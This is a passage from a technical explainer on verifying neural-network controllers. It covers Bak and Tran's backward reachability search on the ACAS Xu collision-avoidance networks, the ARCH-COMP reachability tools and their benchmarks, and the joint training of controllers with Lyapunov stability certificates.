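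The assumptions make the system's task much easier than it would be in real flight. The sensors are perfect, the ownship turns immediately at exactly the advised rate, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. Bak and Tran reasoned that the system should at least be safe under these conditions.

Bak and Tran started from the near collisions and searched backwards for the states that could lead to them. Most researchers compute reachable sets forwards from the starting states, partly because working backwards through a network is particularly hard, as *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) points out. Bak and Tran avoided this difficulty by rounding the positions, headings and speeds before they enter the network. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can run the network forwards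 on each candidate to find which ones produce a given advisory.

The single-state loop from the first section shows how this works. The unsafe plant is x' = 1.6x + u, the network is u = −0.5x and the limit is 2. In this example, the computer rounds x to the nearest 0.5 before the network reads it. The search works backward from the forbidden state 2.1. If the last command was −0.75, the previous state was (2.1 + 0.75)/1.6 = 1.78. This rounds to 2, for which the network outputs −1, so that history is impossible. If the last command was −1, the previous state was 1.94, which also rounds to 2, so the command matches the network's output. Repeating the step leads back through 1.68, 1.52, 1.42, 1.20 and 1.06 to 0.98, which is a permitted start, so the rounded loop is unsafe.

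For the aircraft, the program goes through the same steps with regions in place of single numbers:

1. It divides all near collisions into small pieces. The intruder sits at the origin flying east, and the ownship can be anywhere within 500 feet. In the first attempt, each piece covered a 500-foot square, a band of 100 feet per second for each speed and 1.5 degrees of heading. With five possible last advisories, and with the aircraft either level with each other or changing relative altitude, this made 1,267,200 pieces.
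2. It takes one piece and the advisory that came before it, and moves both aircraft back by one second. For a known advisory the motion is a linear map with an exact inverse, so this step adds no error.
3. It lists every rounded state that overlaps the resulting region and runs the network on each, once for each advisory that could have come before. It keeps only the states for which the network really outputs the advisory assumed in step 2.
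4. If it keeps no state, that history is impossible and the branch ends. If it keeps a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a path from a legitimate start to a near collision. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

If every branch ends without reaching a valid starting point, the rounded system is safe. If the program finds a path, it may exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran take a starting point from the path and replay the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, they halve one rounding step and search again. They proved that this process always ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the original one.

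### Collisions within a minute

The first attempt covered the full operating range, with ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. It usually took less than a minute to find a near collision that also happened in the original system. Bak and Tran describe four cases in detail, two from this attempt and two from later searches over narrower speed ranges.

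| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing paths | 140 ft/s (83 knots) | 1,113 ft/s (660 knots) | The ownship turned as soon as the intruder came into range, and they still nearly collided |
| Tail chase | 114 ft/s (68 knots) | 1,100 ft/s (652 knots) | The advisories turned the ownship back into the intruder's path |
| Fast ownship | 964 ft/s (571 knots) | 1,198 ft/s (710 knots) | The ownship kept turning right in the last seconds and passed at 498.5 feet |
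| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s (66 knots) | 390 ft/s (231 knots) | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the near collision |

The tail chase is the most troubling case because the system caused a near collision that would not have happened without it. The intruder comes from behind, and the ownship is already moving clear of its path. Their starting positions and speeds imply that they would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if both had flown straight. For seven seconds the network's output is clear of conflict. Then, with the intruder still more than ten miles away, the output changes to a weak right turn, and the network keeps advising right turns until the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

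Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix the crossing case because the network would advise a turn earlier. The direction of the turn may also be part of the problem. The near collision came 56 seconds after the first advisory, which is a long time even for a slow aircraft. With Bak and Tran's equations of motion and the same starting figures, a steady weak left turn keeps the aircraft about 2,700 feet apart. The networks instead turned the ownship right, and it ended up flying along roughly the same line as the intruder.

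In the slow-intruder case, the likely cause is how the network receives angles. When an intruder passes directly behind the ownship, the angle that gives its direction jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, although the intruder has hardly moved. The advisory flipped at exactly that moment. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump caused errors in similar networks they trained. They suggest using the sine and cosine of the angle as inputs, because these change smoothly.

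The speeds partly determine how much these cases matter. Christensen and colleagues give 600 knots as the highest ground speed in the current ACAS X standards, and the intruder is faster than that in three of the four encounters. The networks' operating range includes such speeds, so the failures count against the specification. But the slow-intruder case looks most like ordinary traffic.

### A proof for very fast aircraft

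Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with a fast ownship. The program used a finer grid for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. It checked 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes on a 128-processor server and found no path to a near collision. The rounded system is therefore safe in that range, under the stated assumptions. It is not safe between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, where the fast-ownship collision in the table occurs.

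The proven range is about 590 to 710 knots, so most of it lies above the 600-knot limit in the standards. The guarantee would be of little use for an unmanned aircraft. The result is more valuable for showing that the method can prove properties of the whole loop, with all 45 networks and a range of speeds.

The proof also covers only the system with rounded inputs. The original networks could behave differently between the grid points, and Bak and Tran say that the safety of one system does not imply the safety of the other. An engineer could remove this gap by building the rounding into the aircraft's software, so that the proof applies to the system that flies. Bak and Tran think this could be attractive for certification, since rounding usually reduces performance only slightly.

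The program checks the distance only once a second, which leaves a less obvious gap. At the highest speeds in the operating range, two aircraft flying head-on get 2,400 feet closer in that time, so they could cross the entire 1,000-foot danger zone between two checks. Existing methods can extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets, but the published proof does not include this.

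The favourable assumptions make the collisions more convincing, because neither sensor noise nor a slow pilot can explain the tail chase. But they weaken the proof, which assumes instant obedience and so does not cover a crew that hesitates or does something else. Before the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, the pilots of one aircraft followed an air traffic controller whose instructions conflicted with their TCAS advisory.

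The collisions show that the prototype's 45 networks were unsafe in parts of their operating range, but they don't establish anything about later versions of ACAS Xu.

### What 150 million simulations found

Bak and Tran also checked whether plain simulation would have found the same problems. They drew random starting states from the whole operating range, kept the assumption of perfect sensors, and ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number used in the original tests. They ran 100 batches for aircraft at the same altitude and 100 for aircraft changing relative altitude, a total of 150 million simulations of each kind.

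| | Same altitude | Changing relative altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average near collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any of them | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a near collision found by working backwards | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

One batch would have been enough to reveal a problem when the aircraft were at the same altitude. But the slowest intruder in any of the same-altitude near collisions in testing was flying at 928 feet per second, so a tester might well have wrongly concluded that only very fast intruders were dangerous. The backward search found a near collision with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second.

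Simulation was much worse at finding near collisions when altitude changed, because a random start must also have the right timing for the loss of vertical separation. An average of 0.07 near collisions per batch means about seven in 150 million runs. At least 93 of the 100 batches therefore found none, so someone who had run only one batch would probably have reported no near collisions.

Sampling can miss a possible output even in a small problem. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, divided the states of a toy car on a hill into 341,523 cells and looked for every command the network could output in each one. Random sampling missed one command in one cell. A verification program called ReluVal found every command in less than half the time sampling took. Reluplex took about 16 hours and, because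 of rounding in its arithmetic, reported three extra commands, all from points just outside the cells.

### Bounding the probability of a collision

Bak and Tran's specification forbids every near collision, which is reasonable only because they assume the intruder flies straight. They acknowledge that a faster intruder could hit the ownship if it manoeuvred to do so. No controller could meet the specification against such an intruder, so a method that only checks whether a collision is possible would classify every system as unsafe.

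The aviation community usually measures the probability of a near collision, which Katz and colleagues call one of the most common safety metrics in their 2025 review. To estimate it, engineers build an *encounter model*, a statistical description of how aircraft behave near one another. One set of models draws on nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. A simulation then generates encounters in proportion to how often they occur, so a 650-knot intruder overtaking a 70-knot drone would have very little effect on the estimate. For the prototype networks, Bak and Tran quote an earlier estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the probability of a near collision, with sensor and control errors included.

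This is a sensible way to decide whether a system does more good than harm. Bak and Tran object that it can hide cases like the tail chase, because a system that prevents many collisions and causes a few still gets a good score. The objection seems right and is a reason to count the caused collisions separately, but the average still has some value. Like any result from a sample, a simulated average also comes with no guarantee.

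Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, found a way to prove an upper bound on the probability. (The lead author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of *Reluplex*.) They divide the states into cells and use a verification program to find every advisory the network could output somewhere in each cell. They also need a model of the aircraft's motion in which each advisory has a few possible outcomes with known probabilities. The bound P for a cell c is then

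P(c) = max over advisories a of [ Σ p_i · max P(c') ]

where a runs over the advisories possible in c, p_i is the probability of outcome i, and the inner maximum covers all the cells c' that this outcome could lead to. Near-collision cells have P = 1, and dynamic programming works backwards from them, much as it does when it builds the table.

Suppose the network might advise either a climb or nothing in some cell. A climb leads with probability 0.8 to cells whose worst bound is 0.01 and with probability 0.2 to cells whose worst bound is 0.20, which gives 0.048. With no advisory, the same calculation gives 0.10. The cell is assigned 0.10, even if only a tiny part of it gets no advisory. Taking the worst case over both the next cells and the possible advisories keeps the bound safe, but can make it too loose to be useful. In a test with the intruder descending at 90 feet per second, the first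 bound was 1.0, which is true of any probability. Splitting the cells where the estimates varied most lowered the bound to 0.0268, but required 12 million cells.

Katz and colleagues applied the method to a simplified system that advises climbs and descents, not to the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The probability of a near collision is below 0.0605 for every starting state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and below 0.0473 if both are in level flight. The full calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. The networks had 125 neurons each and four inputs. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise turns, have 300 neurons each and five inputs, so they would be considerably harder to analyze.

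The 6 per cent risk is an upper bound for the worst starting state in an encounter that has already begun. The motion model is also pessimistic, because it assumes that an ownship under an advisory accelerates the wrong way 20 per cent of the time. Ordinary simulations gave lower figures with a similar pattern, and the original table scored only slightly better than the networks. Even so, the bound is too high to support a claim that the system is safe. Its validity also depends on the assumed probabilities, which would have to come from data on real pilots and traffic.

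### The 45 networks since 2025

The ACAS Xu networks are still a standard test for verification programs, which mostly check one network evaluation at a time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 186 tasks made from the ten Reluplex properties and allows 116 seconds for each. The original Reluplex runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability that a random input violates one of the properties, but this probability does not account for the aircraft's motion.

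*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general backward analysis of the whole loop that handles nonlinear plants. The method computes an outer and an inner estimate of the states that lead to a given set, and combines them with forward analysis. The loop is safe if the outer estimate for a forbidden set contains no starting state, and unsafe if the inner estimate contains one. The paper reports much better results than earlier methods on a range of benchmarks.

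Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center instead corrected the network's errors one by one. Their *Safety Net* runs the network on every grid point of the original table and stores the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the stored advisories override the network's. They built it for simplified versions of the turning and climbing systems. The networks reproduced at least 97 per cent of the table entries, and the complete turning system took up almost 1,000 times less space than its table.

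The combination always agrees with the table at the grid points, which is a stronger network-level property than any of the ten in *Reluplex*, but this agreement is not guaranteed at states between those points. An earlier version did cover whole regions, but only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft with no vertical separation left. Agreement with the table prevents collisions only if the table's own advice prevents them. Bak and Tran analysed the networks, not the table, so it remains unclear whether the table would also have turned the ownship back into the intruder's path.

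## Adaptive cruise control and other benchmark loops: computing every state a system can reach

Bak and Tran's backward search relied on linear equations of motion and rounded inputs. Most programs for other control loops work forwards. For each moment after the start, they compute a set that contains every state the loop can be in at that moment. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the loop is safe for the time the calculation covers.

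The researchers who write these programs compare them each year in ARCH-COMP, which has a category for neural controllers. The organisers call it a friendly competition and do not rank the entrants. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth edition, in which four programs attempted 12 benchmarks on the same computer.

### A car behind a braking car

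The adaptive cruise control benchmark has six state variables: the position, speed and acceleration of the controlled car, called the *ego car*, and of the car ahead. For each car,

rate of change of a = −2a + 2c − 0.0001·v²

where a is the acceleration, c the commanded acceleration and v the speed. The acceleration therefore follows the command with a lag of about half a second, and the last term is air drag.

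The network has five layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.1 seconds it reads the set speed (30 metres per second), the desired time gap (1.4 seconds), the ego car's speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. It outputs the ego car's commanded acceleration.

At the start the ego car is 10 to 11 metres along the road, travelling at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The other car is at 90 to 110 metres, travelling at 32 to 32.2. The car ahead then brakes with a constant command of −2 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds, the distance between them must satisfy

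distance ≥ 10 + 1.4·(ego speed)

which comes to 52 metres at 30 metres per second. This is much stricter than forbidding a collision.

Two other benchmarks are considerably harder. One is a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Each position and velocity coordinate starts anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. Within a horizon of five seconds, the quadrotor must bring its altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there. The other is a small spacecraft approaching a second one, with four state variables and a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. For 40 seconds, its speed must stay below a limit that falls as the distance shrinks. In the worst starting state, the spacecraft is moving at 0.396 metres per second, just under the limit of 0.403.

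### From one set of states to the next

A program first encloses the starting states in a shape that it can store in a few numbers, such as a box. It then has to bound every command the network could output for a state in that shape. The weighted sums in a network are easy to bound, but the ReLU has a bend at zero. If a neuron's input z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number h, two straight lines enclose its output:

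α·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ h·(z − l)/(h − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the bent graph, and the lower line is valid for any α between 0 and 1. *Linear bound propagation* replaces each neuron with such a pair of lines and carries them through the layers. This gives two linear functions of the state that bound the command from below and above.

The two-neuron network from the first section, u = −0.5x, makes a small example. For x between −1 and 1, and with α = 0.5 in both neurons, the method gives

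−0.5x − 0.25 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.25

The slope is right, and the bounds are off by 0.25 on either side.

Next, the program computes how the set changes under the plant's equations while the command stays constant. Many programs use a *Taylor model*, which is a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) explains how a program can verify that interval. The program guesses an interval, puts the polynomial and the guess through the plant's equations, and accepts the guess if the resulting error lies inside it. If not, it tries a larger one. The enclosure holds at every moment between two commands, so it avoids the gap that Bak and Tran left by checking the distance only once a second.

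The enclosure at the end of the interval is the starting set for the next command. Cruise control repeats this for 50 rounds. If all the sets satisfy the specification, the program has proved that the loop does too. If one of them overlaps a forbidden state, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist only of states that the real loop never enters. Disproving the specification requires an actual trajectory that violates it.

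### What the programs proved

The table gives the seconds each program took to prove a specification in 2026. A dash means that the team reported no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Simple car driving to a target | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 | 135 | not proved | – |
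| Same robot, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | inconclusive | – |
| Spacecraft docking | inconclusive | – | inconclusive | – |

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks a year earlier. It included a fifth program, NNV, which proved the cruise control specification in 27 seconds but was not in the 2026 edition. The verdicts of the other four programs hardly changed between the two editions. The main improvement was in JuliaReach's speed. On a double pendulum, for example, its time fell from 40 minutes to 14.

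Programs can often show quickly that a system violates its specification. For a 12-state aeroplane, three programs each took less than seven seconds to find a trajectory that violates the specification.

The immrax figures are not quite comparable with the rest, because immrax assumes that the command changes continuously, while the other programs hold it constant between samples. The other three programs proved that a single pendulum reaches its permitted range in time. For the same network and plant under continuous control, the immrax team found a starting state from which the pendulum arrives too late. The controller's correctness therefore depends partly on the sampling period, as with the disk-drive arm in the first section.

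How long a proof takes also depends on how engineers trained the network. For the obstacle benchmark, they trained one controller in the ordinary way on single states and the other on whole sets of nearby states. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster. Shen and Chou also add the size of the reachable set to the quantity that training minimises. Their controllers tracked slightly less well but had much smaller computed reachable sets.

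### Why the error grows

The single-state plant from the first section, with a = 1, is enough to show how a sound calculation can become useless. The loop is

x' = x + u, with u = −0.5x

and x starts between −1 and 1. Each step halves the state, so the true set is [−0.5, 0.5] after one step and [−0.25, 0.25] after two.

Suppose a program stores only the range of each quantity and does not record how u depends on x. It computes exact ranges of [−1, 1] for x and [−0.5, 0.5] for u, then adds them to get [−1.5, 1.5] for x + u. Reaching the upper end would require x = 1 and u = 0.5 at the same time, but the network outputs −0.5 when x is 1.

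The next step starts from the enlarged set, so the same mistake multiplies it by 1.5 again.

| Step | True set | Computed from ranges alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 5 | ±0.031 | ±7.6 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 |

If the specification requires x to stay between −2 and 2, the program can no longer prove this after the second step, even though the loop is stable and x never comes near either limit. A tighter bound on the network would not help, because the bound on u was already exact, and this is a practical reason to analyze the loop as a whole.

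Something similar probably happens in the docking benchmark, where CORA's computed set grew enormously over the 40 seconds while simulated trajectories stayed well behaved. Sasaki and colleagues blame the curved speed limit in the benchmark's specification, which is the only nonlinear specification in the contest. That may be part of the explanation, but the set's growth does not depend on the specification, and JuliaReach completed a proof under the same speed limit when its developers halved the range of starting velocities. For the quadrotor, they had to shrink the range of each of the six uncertain coordinates a hundredfold, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

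### Keeping track of what depends on what

The remedy is to store the dependence between quantities. A *zonotope* describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. In the example, x = e and u = −0.5e share the unknown e, so their sum is 0.5e, which gives the exact set. CORA uses a more flexible version with polynomials in the unknowns.

Linear bounds on the network work similarly. Adding x to the bounds above gives x' between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.25, so the next set is [−0.75, 0.75]. The computed set is still larger than the true set, but it shrinks by a quarter at every step, and the program can prove the specification.

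According to Shen and Chou, earlier programs that combined Taylor models with linear bound propagation typically turned the set of reachable states into a box each time they passed it to the network. Their program, DiffReach, keeps the linear terms throughout. On a simulated quadrotor, DiffReach took about as long as immrax and produced much tighter sets, and up to 95 per cent of immrax's runs ended with a set of infinite size. However, the comparison appears to be with immrax's plain interval method, and for most of its contest results the immrax team used a method that gives tighter sets.

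Ignoring the dependence between state variables can also make the computed set too large. Suppose a plant turns a square of states by 45 degrees at each step. The square never grows, but after the first step the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. If a program turns the previous box at each step and draws a new upright box around it, the box is 16 times too wide after one full turn.

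In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues reduce this error by treating the whole run as one large network, in which copies of the controller alternate with copies of the plant's equations. Their program, CLIPPER, also encloses these equations between linear functions, so it can carry linear bounds from a late step back to the starting state. Because this joint calculation is slow, CLIPPER does it only for the steps where a quicker check with boxes fails.

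### Splitting the set

A program can also cut the set into pieces and treat each one separately. If the program that tracks only ranges splits [−1, 1] at zero, the right half has x in [0, 1] and u in [−0.5, 0], so x' lies in [−0.5, 1]. The left half mirrors it, and together they give [−1, 1], which is narrower than the [−1.5, 1.5] found without splitting. Four equal pieces give [−0.75, 0.75], and eight give [−0.625, 0.625].

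With linear bounds, two pieces are enough to get the exact answer. When x is positive, the first neuron is always active and the second is always inactive, so neither needs an approximation.

*Branch and bound* does this selectively. The program computes a bound for the whole set. If the bound is too loose to determine whether the set satisfies the specification, the program splits the set in two and tries again on each half. It can split the range of a state variable or split on whether a neuron is active. It stops when every piece satisfies the specification or one contains a real violation.

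Choosing which variables to divide matters because each divided variable multiplies the number of pieces. Dividing each of the quadrotor's 12 variables into eight parts would make about 69 billion pieces. CROWN-Reach proved the quadrotor specification with 1,024 pieces by dividing each of the three position coordinates into eight parts and one velocity into two, and it still took almost an hour.

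Shen and Chou's gains vary by system. In one test, splitting the starting set into eight cut the volume of the computed set from 91.9 to 27.6 and raised the running time from 2 to 5 milliseconds. Adjusting the calculation by gradient descent, without changing the underlying method, brought the volume down to 18.2 in about 0.1 seconds. For a robot arm with ten joints, splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced the horizontal spread of the hand's computed position only from 0.84 to 0.74. A dense sample of trajectories had a spread of 0.48, so much of the difference is probably error in the computed set.

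CLIPPER can also split the set of states partway through a run, which is not possible when a program checks a single evaluation of a network. It first makes the split that it estimates will tighten the final bound most. On two benchmarks, with both methods using 96 pieces, this gave final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states, but took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with two older solvers that encode each neuron exactly, as either active or inactive. On cruise control, CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds, and the older solvers took 12 and 111 seconds. On the simple car, it took 79 seconds, and they took more than one hour and more than four hours. The researchers report that CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 benchmark problems, but four of those 10 have specifications that are false in the version they used, and for these "solved" means only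 that CLIPPER computed the reachable sets. It proved six of the eight specifications that hold. CLIPPER too failed on the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft.

CORA was faster on the simple car and on both obstacle problems. The researchers think this is because CLIPPER still returns each set as a box aligned with the coordinate axes, which fits badly when the vehicle turns.

### Working from both ends

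The error builds up with every step, so taking fewer steps forwards can help. In FaBRIC, the method from the previous section that combines both directions, Akinwande and colleagues cover most of the horizon forwards from the starting states and the last few steps backwards from the forbidden set. The loop is safe if no forward set overlaps the forbidden set and the last forward set also overlaps none of the backward sets. The loop is sure to reach a goal if the last forward set lies inside a set of states that are certain to end up there.

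To compute a backward step, the program must bound the network's output before it knows which states matter. FaBRIC starts with the entire operating range and repeatedly narrows it. An example with plain ranges shows the idea. In the loop x' = x + u, suppose states of 2 or more are forbidden and x can be anywhere from −10 to 10. The command is then at most 5, so only states of at least 2 − 5 = −3 can lead to a forbidden one. For x between −3 and 10, the command is at most 1.5, which raises the lower limit to 0.5. Further rounds give 2.25, 3.13 and 3.56, approaching the true value of 4. The third round is enough to show that no state between −1 and 1 can lead to a forbidden one in one step.

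Compared with an earlier method, this narrowing made the backward sets more than 40 times smaller for the simple car and more than 2,900 times smaller for a rotating rigid body with six state variables. Its effect on the total time was less consistent. The table shows the total time in seconds for the largest network in each case.

| Benchmark | Forward only | FaBRIC, avoiding forbidden states | FaBRIC, reaching the goal |
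|---|---|---|---|
| Cart on a spring | 3.3 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Simple car | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Rotating body | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

One forward run answers both questions, while FaBRIC needs a separate run for each, so it is fair to compare the forward run's time with the sum of the last two columns. By that measure, FaBRIC is 3.7 times faster for the simple car but takes about twice as long for the rotating body and nearly eight times as long for the cart. Akinwande and colleagues chose the number of backward steps by hand, and a better choice might change these figures.

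### What a finished proof covers

The cruise control proof covers five seconds of driving. Under the benchmark's equations, an ego car that ignored the car ahead and always commanded zero acceleration would also meet the specification. In the worst case, it would be about 68 metres behind after five seconds, when the specification requires about 52, and it would break the safe distance in the seventh second. The benchmark is useful for comparing programs, but a proof of this specification is weak evidence that the network is a good cruise controller.

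The proof also holds for only one set of starting states and one manoeuvre, so it does not cover a car ahead that brakes harder or an error in the measured distance. Some starting sets are tiny. The simple car starts within a square 0.05 units wide, with its heading known to 0.01 radians. Covering a square 10 units wide would take 40,000 such sets for a single heading and speed. The networks are small too, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

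Finally, the proof applies to a model of the plant. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous equations with steps in which each state variable changes at a constant rate. In this version, their sampled trajectories violated three specifications that the contest's programs had proved for continuous time, one for the single pendulum and two for the cart on a spring. Both results can be correct because they concern different models. Shen and Chou move further from the real machine in some experiments, where a neural network trained on data serves as the plant's equations. They state that the guarantees then apply to the learned model, and suggest adding a measured bound on its error.

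Proofs over a longer horizon would be more useful, but the error grows as the horizon lengthens. When Shen and Chou extended their quadrotor runs to five times the original length, 42 per cent ended with a set of infinite size. Among the rest, the typical computed set had 18.6 times the volume filled by sampled trajectories. Splitting the roll, pitch and yaw angles reduced these figures to 24 per cent and 6.2 times. For proofs with no time limit, researchers usually use certificates, which do not require following the loop step by step.

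## A quadrotor and a vertical collision avoider: proofs without a time limit

With a certificate, engineers need to prove a condition for only one step. If the condition holds throughout a region that the state cannot leave, the same argument applies after every step, so the proof covers any number of steps.

### A quantity that only falls

The best-known certificate is the *Lyapunov function*, which dates from 1892. It is a function V that gives each state a number, rather like an energy. In some region around the target, V must satisfy three conditions:

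- V is zero at the target.
- V is positive everywhere else.
- V falls by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step, so V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(state).

For the single-state loop x' = 0.7x, V = x² is enough. The next value of V is 0.49x², so V falls by 51 per cent at each step. After ten steps it is below a thousandth of its starting value. Because V never rises, a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there. If the plant's number a is only known to be 1.2 ± 0.2, each step multiplies the state by a factor between 0.5 and 0.9. V then falls by at least 19 per cent at each step, so the same V works for every plant in the range.

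*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* gives a version for loops with outside disturbances, in which V may gain a little at each step if it also loses enough. Suppose the network's command is off by an error w of up to 0.1, so that x' = 0.7x + w. A little algebra gives

V(next state) ≤ 0.7·V(state) + (10/3)·w²

The last term is at most 0.033. When V is 0.111, the loop removes 30 per cent of it, which is also 0.033, so V cannot rise above 0.111 if it starts below it. V = 0.111 corresponds to x = 1/3, the same bound the first section gave for this copying error.

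Most plants satisfy the conditions only near the target, because motors and control surfaces have limits. Suppose that a = 1.2 and the command −0.5x is limited to values between −0.5 and 0.5. When x is above 1, the command stays at −0.5 and the next state is 1.2x − 0.5, which is smaller than x only when x is below 2.5. The loop therefore converges to zero if it starts between −2.5 and 2.5, and diverges if it starts further out. The set of states from which a loop converges is its *region of attraction*, and a Lyapunov function proves convergence for some part of this region.

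### Training the controller and its certificate together

Finding V by hand is hard for a nonlinear plant with a neural controller. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) train the controller and V together. V is either a second network or a quadratic function with adjustable coefficients. Either form guarantees the first two conditions, but the third has to be proved.

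The proof uses a box of states around the target and a threshold ρ. From every state in the box with V below ρ, V must fall by the fraction κ and the next state must still be in the box. The proof does not cover states where V is at least ρ. If the loop starts in the part of the box where V is below ρ, it stays there and converges to the target.

Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box. In the example with the limited command, a box from −3 to 3 would fail this test, because x = 2.8 leads to 2.86. With ρ = 4 and κ = 0.09, the newer condition holds and proves convergence from every state between −2 and 2. A smaller κ guarantees only slower convergence but allows a larger region. With κ = 0.01, the region extends almost to ±2.44.

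The earlier methods also kept only the largest level set of V that fits inside the box. Yang and colleagues give an example with two state variables in which every state in the square converges, but the older approach certifies only the circle inside it, which covers 79 per cent of the square's area.

Their training goes through a cycle:

1. The program samples states on the edge of the box, follows the gradient of V to find its lowest value there, and sets ρ to a multiple of that value.
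2. It takes random states in the box and moves each one by gradient steps towards a larger violation of the condition. Any state that violates the condition is a *counterexample*.
3. It adds the counterexamples to a growing collection and retrains the controller and V to reduce the violations. Further terms in the cost function enlarge the region and keep the weights small, which makes the final check easier.
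4. It repeats these steps, starting with a small box and gradually enlarging it.
5. After training, the verifier α,β-CROWN checks the condition over the whole box with bound propagation and branch and bound. Repeated checks with different values of ρ find the largest one that it can prove.

The unsafe plant from the first section, x' = 1.6x + u, illustrates a single round. With u = −0.5x and V = x², the state x = 1 leads to 1.1, so V rises from 1 to 1.21 and the search finds a counterexample. Retraining might change the network to u = −0.9x, which makes the loop x' = 0.7x and leaves no counterexample.

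Earlier methods ran a slow exact solver in every round to look for counterexamples. Yang and colleagues found that the faster gradient search was enough to guide training. Because that search can miss counterexamples, the guarantee comes entirely from the last step. That step is hardest close to the target, where V and its decrease both approach zero and even slightly loose bounds can fail to show that V is falling. For plants modelled in continuous time, the tutorial leaves a small neighbourhood of the target out of the check. The proof then shows that the state enters the neighbourhood and stays there, but not that it reaches the target.

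### How large the proven regions are

The quadrotor in these tests moves only in a vertical plane, so it has six state variables instead of the twelve in the contest benchmark. In two of the tests the controller does not receive the full state, so a second network, called an *observer*, estimates it from the sensor readings. The proven region lies inside the box in the table.

| Plant | What the controller receives | Hidden layers of controller | Box around the target | Time for final check |
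|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Full state | 4 of 8 neurons | ±12 radians, ±12 radians per second | 33 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | Full state | 2 of 8 neurons | ±0.75 m in each direction, ±90° of tilt, ±4 m/s | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum | Angle only | 3 of 8 neurons | ±72°, estimate wrong by up to 18° | 94 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | Six lidar distances | 2 of 8 neurons | Height ±0.1 m, tilt ±36°, estimates wrong by up to 0.05 m and 18° | 8.9 hours |

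The first pendulum result is less impressive than it looks because the motor can produce about eight times the largest torque that gravity exerts, enough to lift the pendulum from any angle. In the angle-only test, Yang and colleagues limited the motor to a third of gravity's largest torque. That motor cannot hold the pendulum still at more than about 19 degrees from upright, so the controller has to use the pendulum's swing. With a motor four times as strong, they could widen the box to ±126 degrees.

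The lidar result was among the first proofs of stability for a neural controller that has to estimate its state, but it covers only heights within 10 centimetres of the target. The quadrotor also recovered from many states outside the proven region, but only in simulation. The proofs also model the plants' motion in discrete steps, so they don't cover the motion between steps.

With partial sensing, the proof takes a lot of computation because it must cover every combination of true state and estimation error. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) notes that partial sensing adds both input dimensions and an observer network. The lidar quadrotor has four state variables and four estimation errors, and eight dimensions is the most that Yang and colleagues managed. They leave higher dimensions, camera images and point clouds to future work, so a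 controller that reads a camera is well outside the range of these proofs.

Training can also make the final check easier. According to the tutorial, controllers trained only on counterexamples usually need a carefully chosen starting point and may still be hard to verify. *Certified training* uses the verifier's bounds in the cost function. The program divides the box into pieces, computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin by which each piece satisfies the condition, and adjusts the weights to raise any bound below zero. If training cannot raise a bound far enough, the program splits that piece. For the planar quadrotor, this produced a controller that the verifier could check five times faster.

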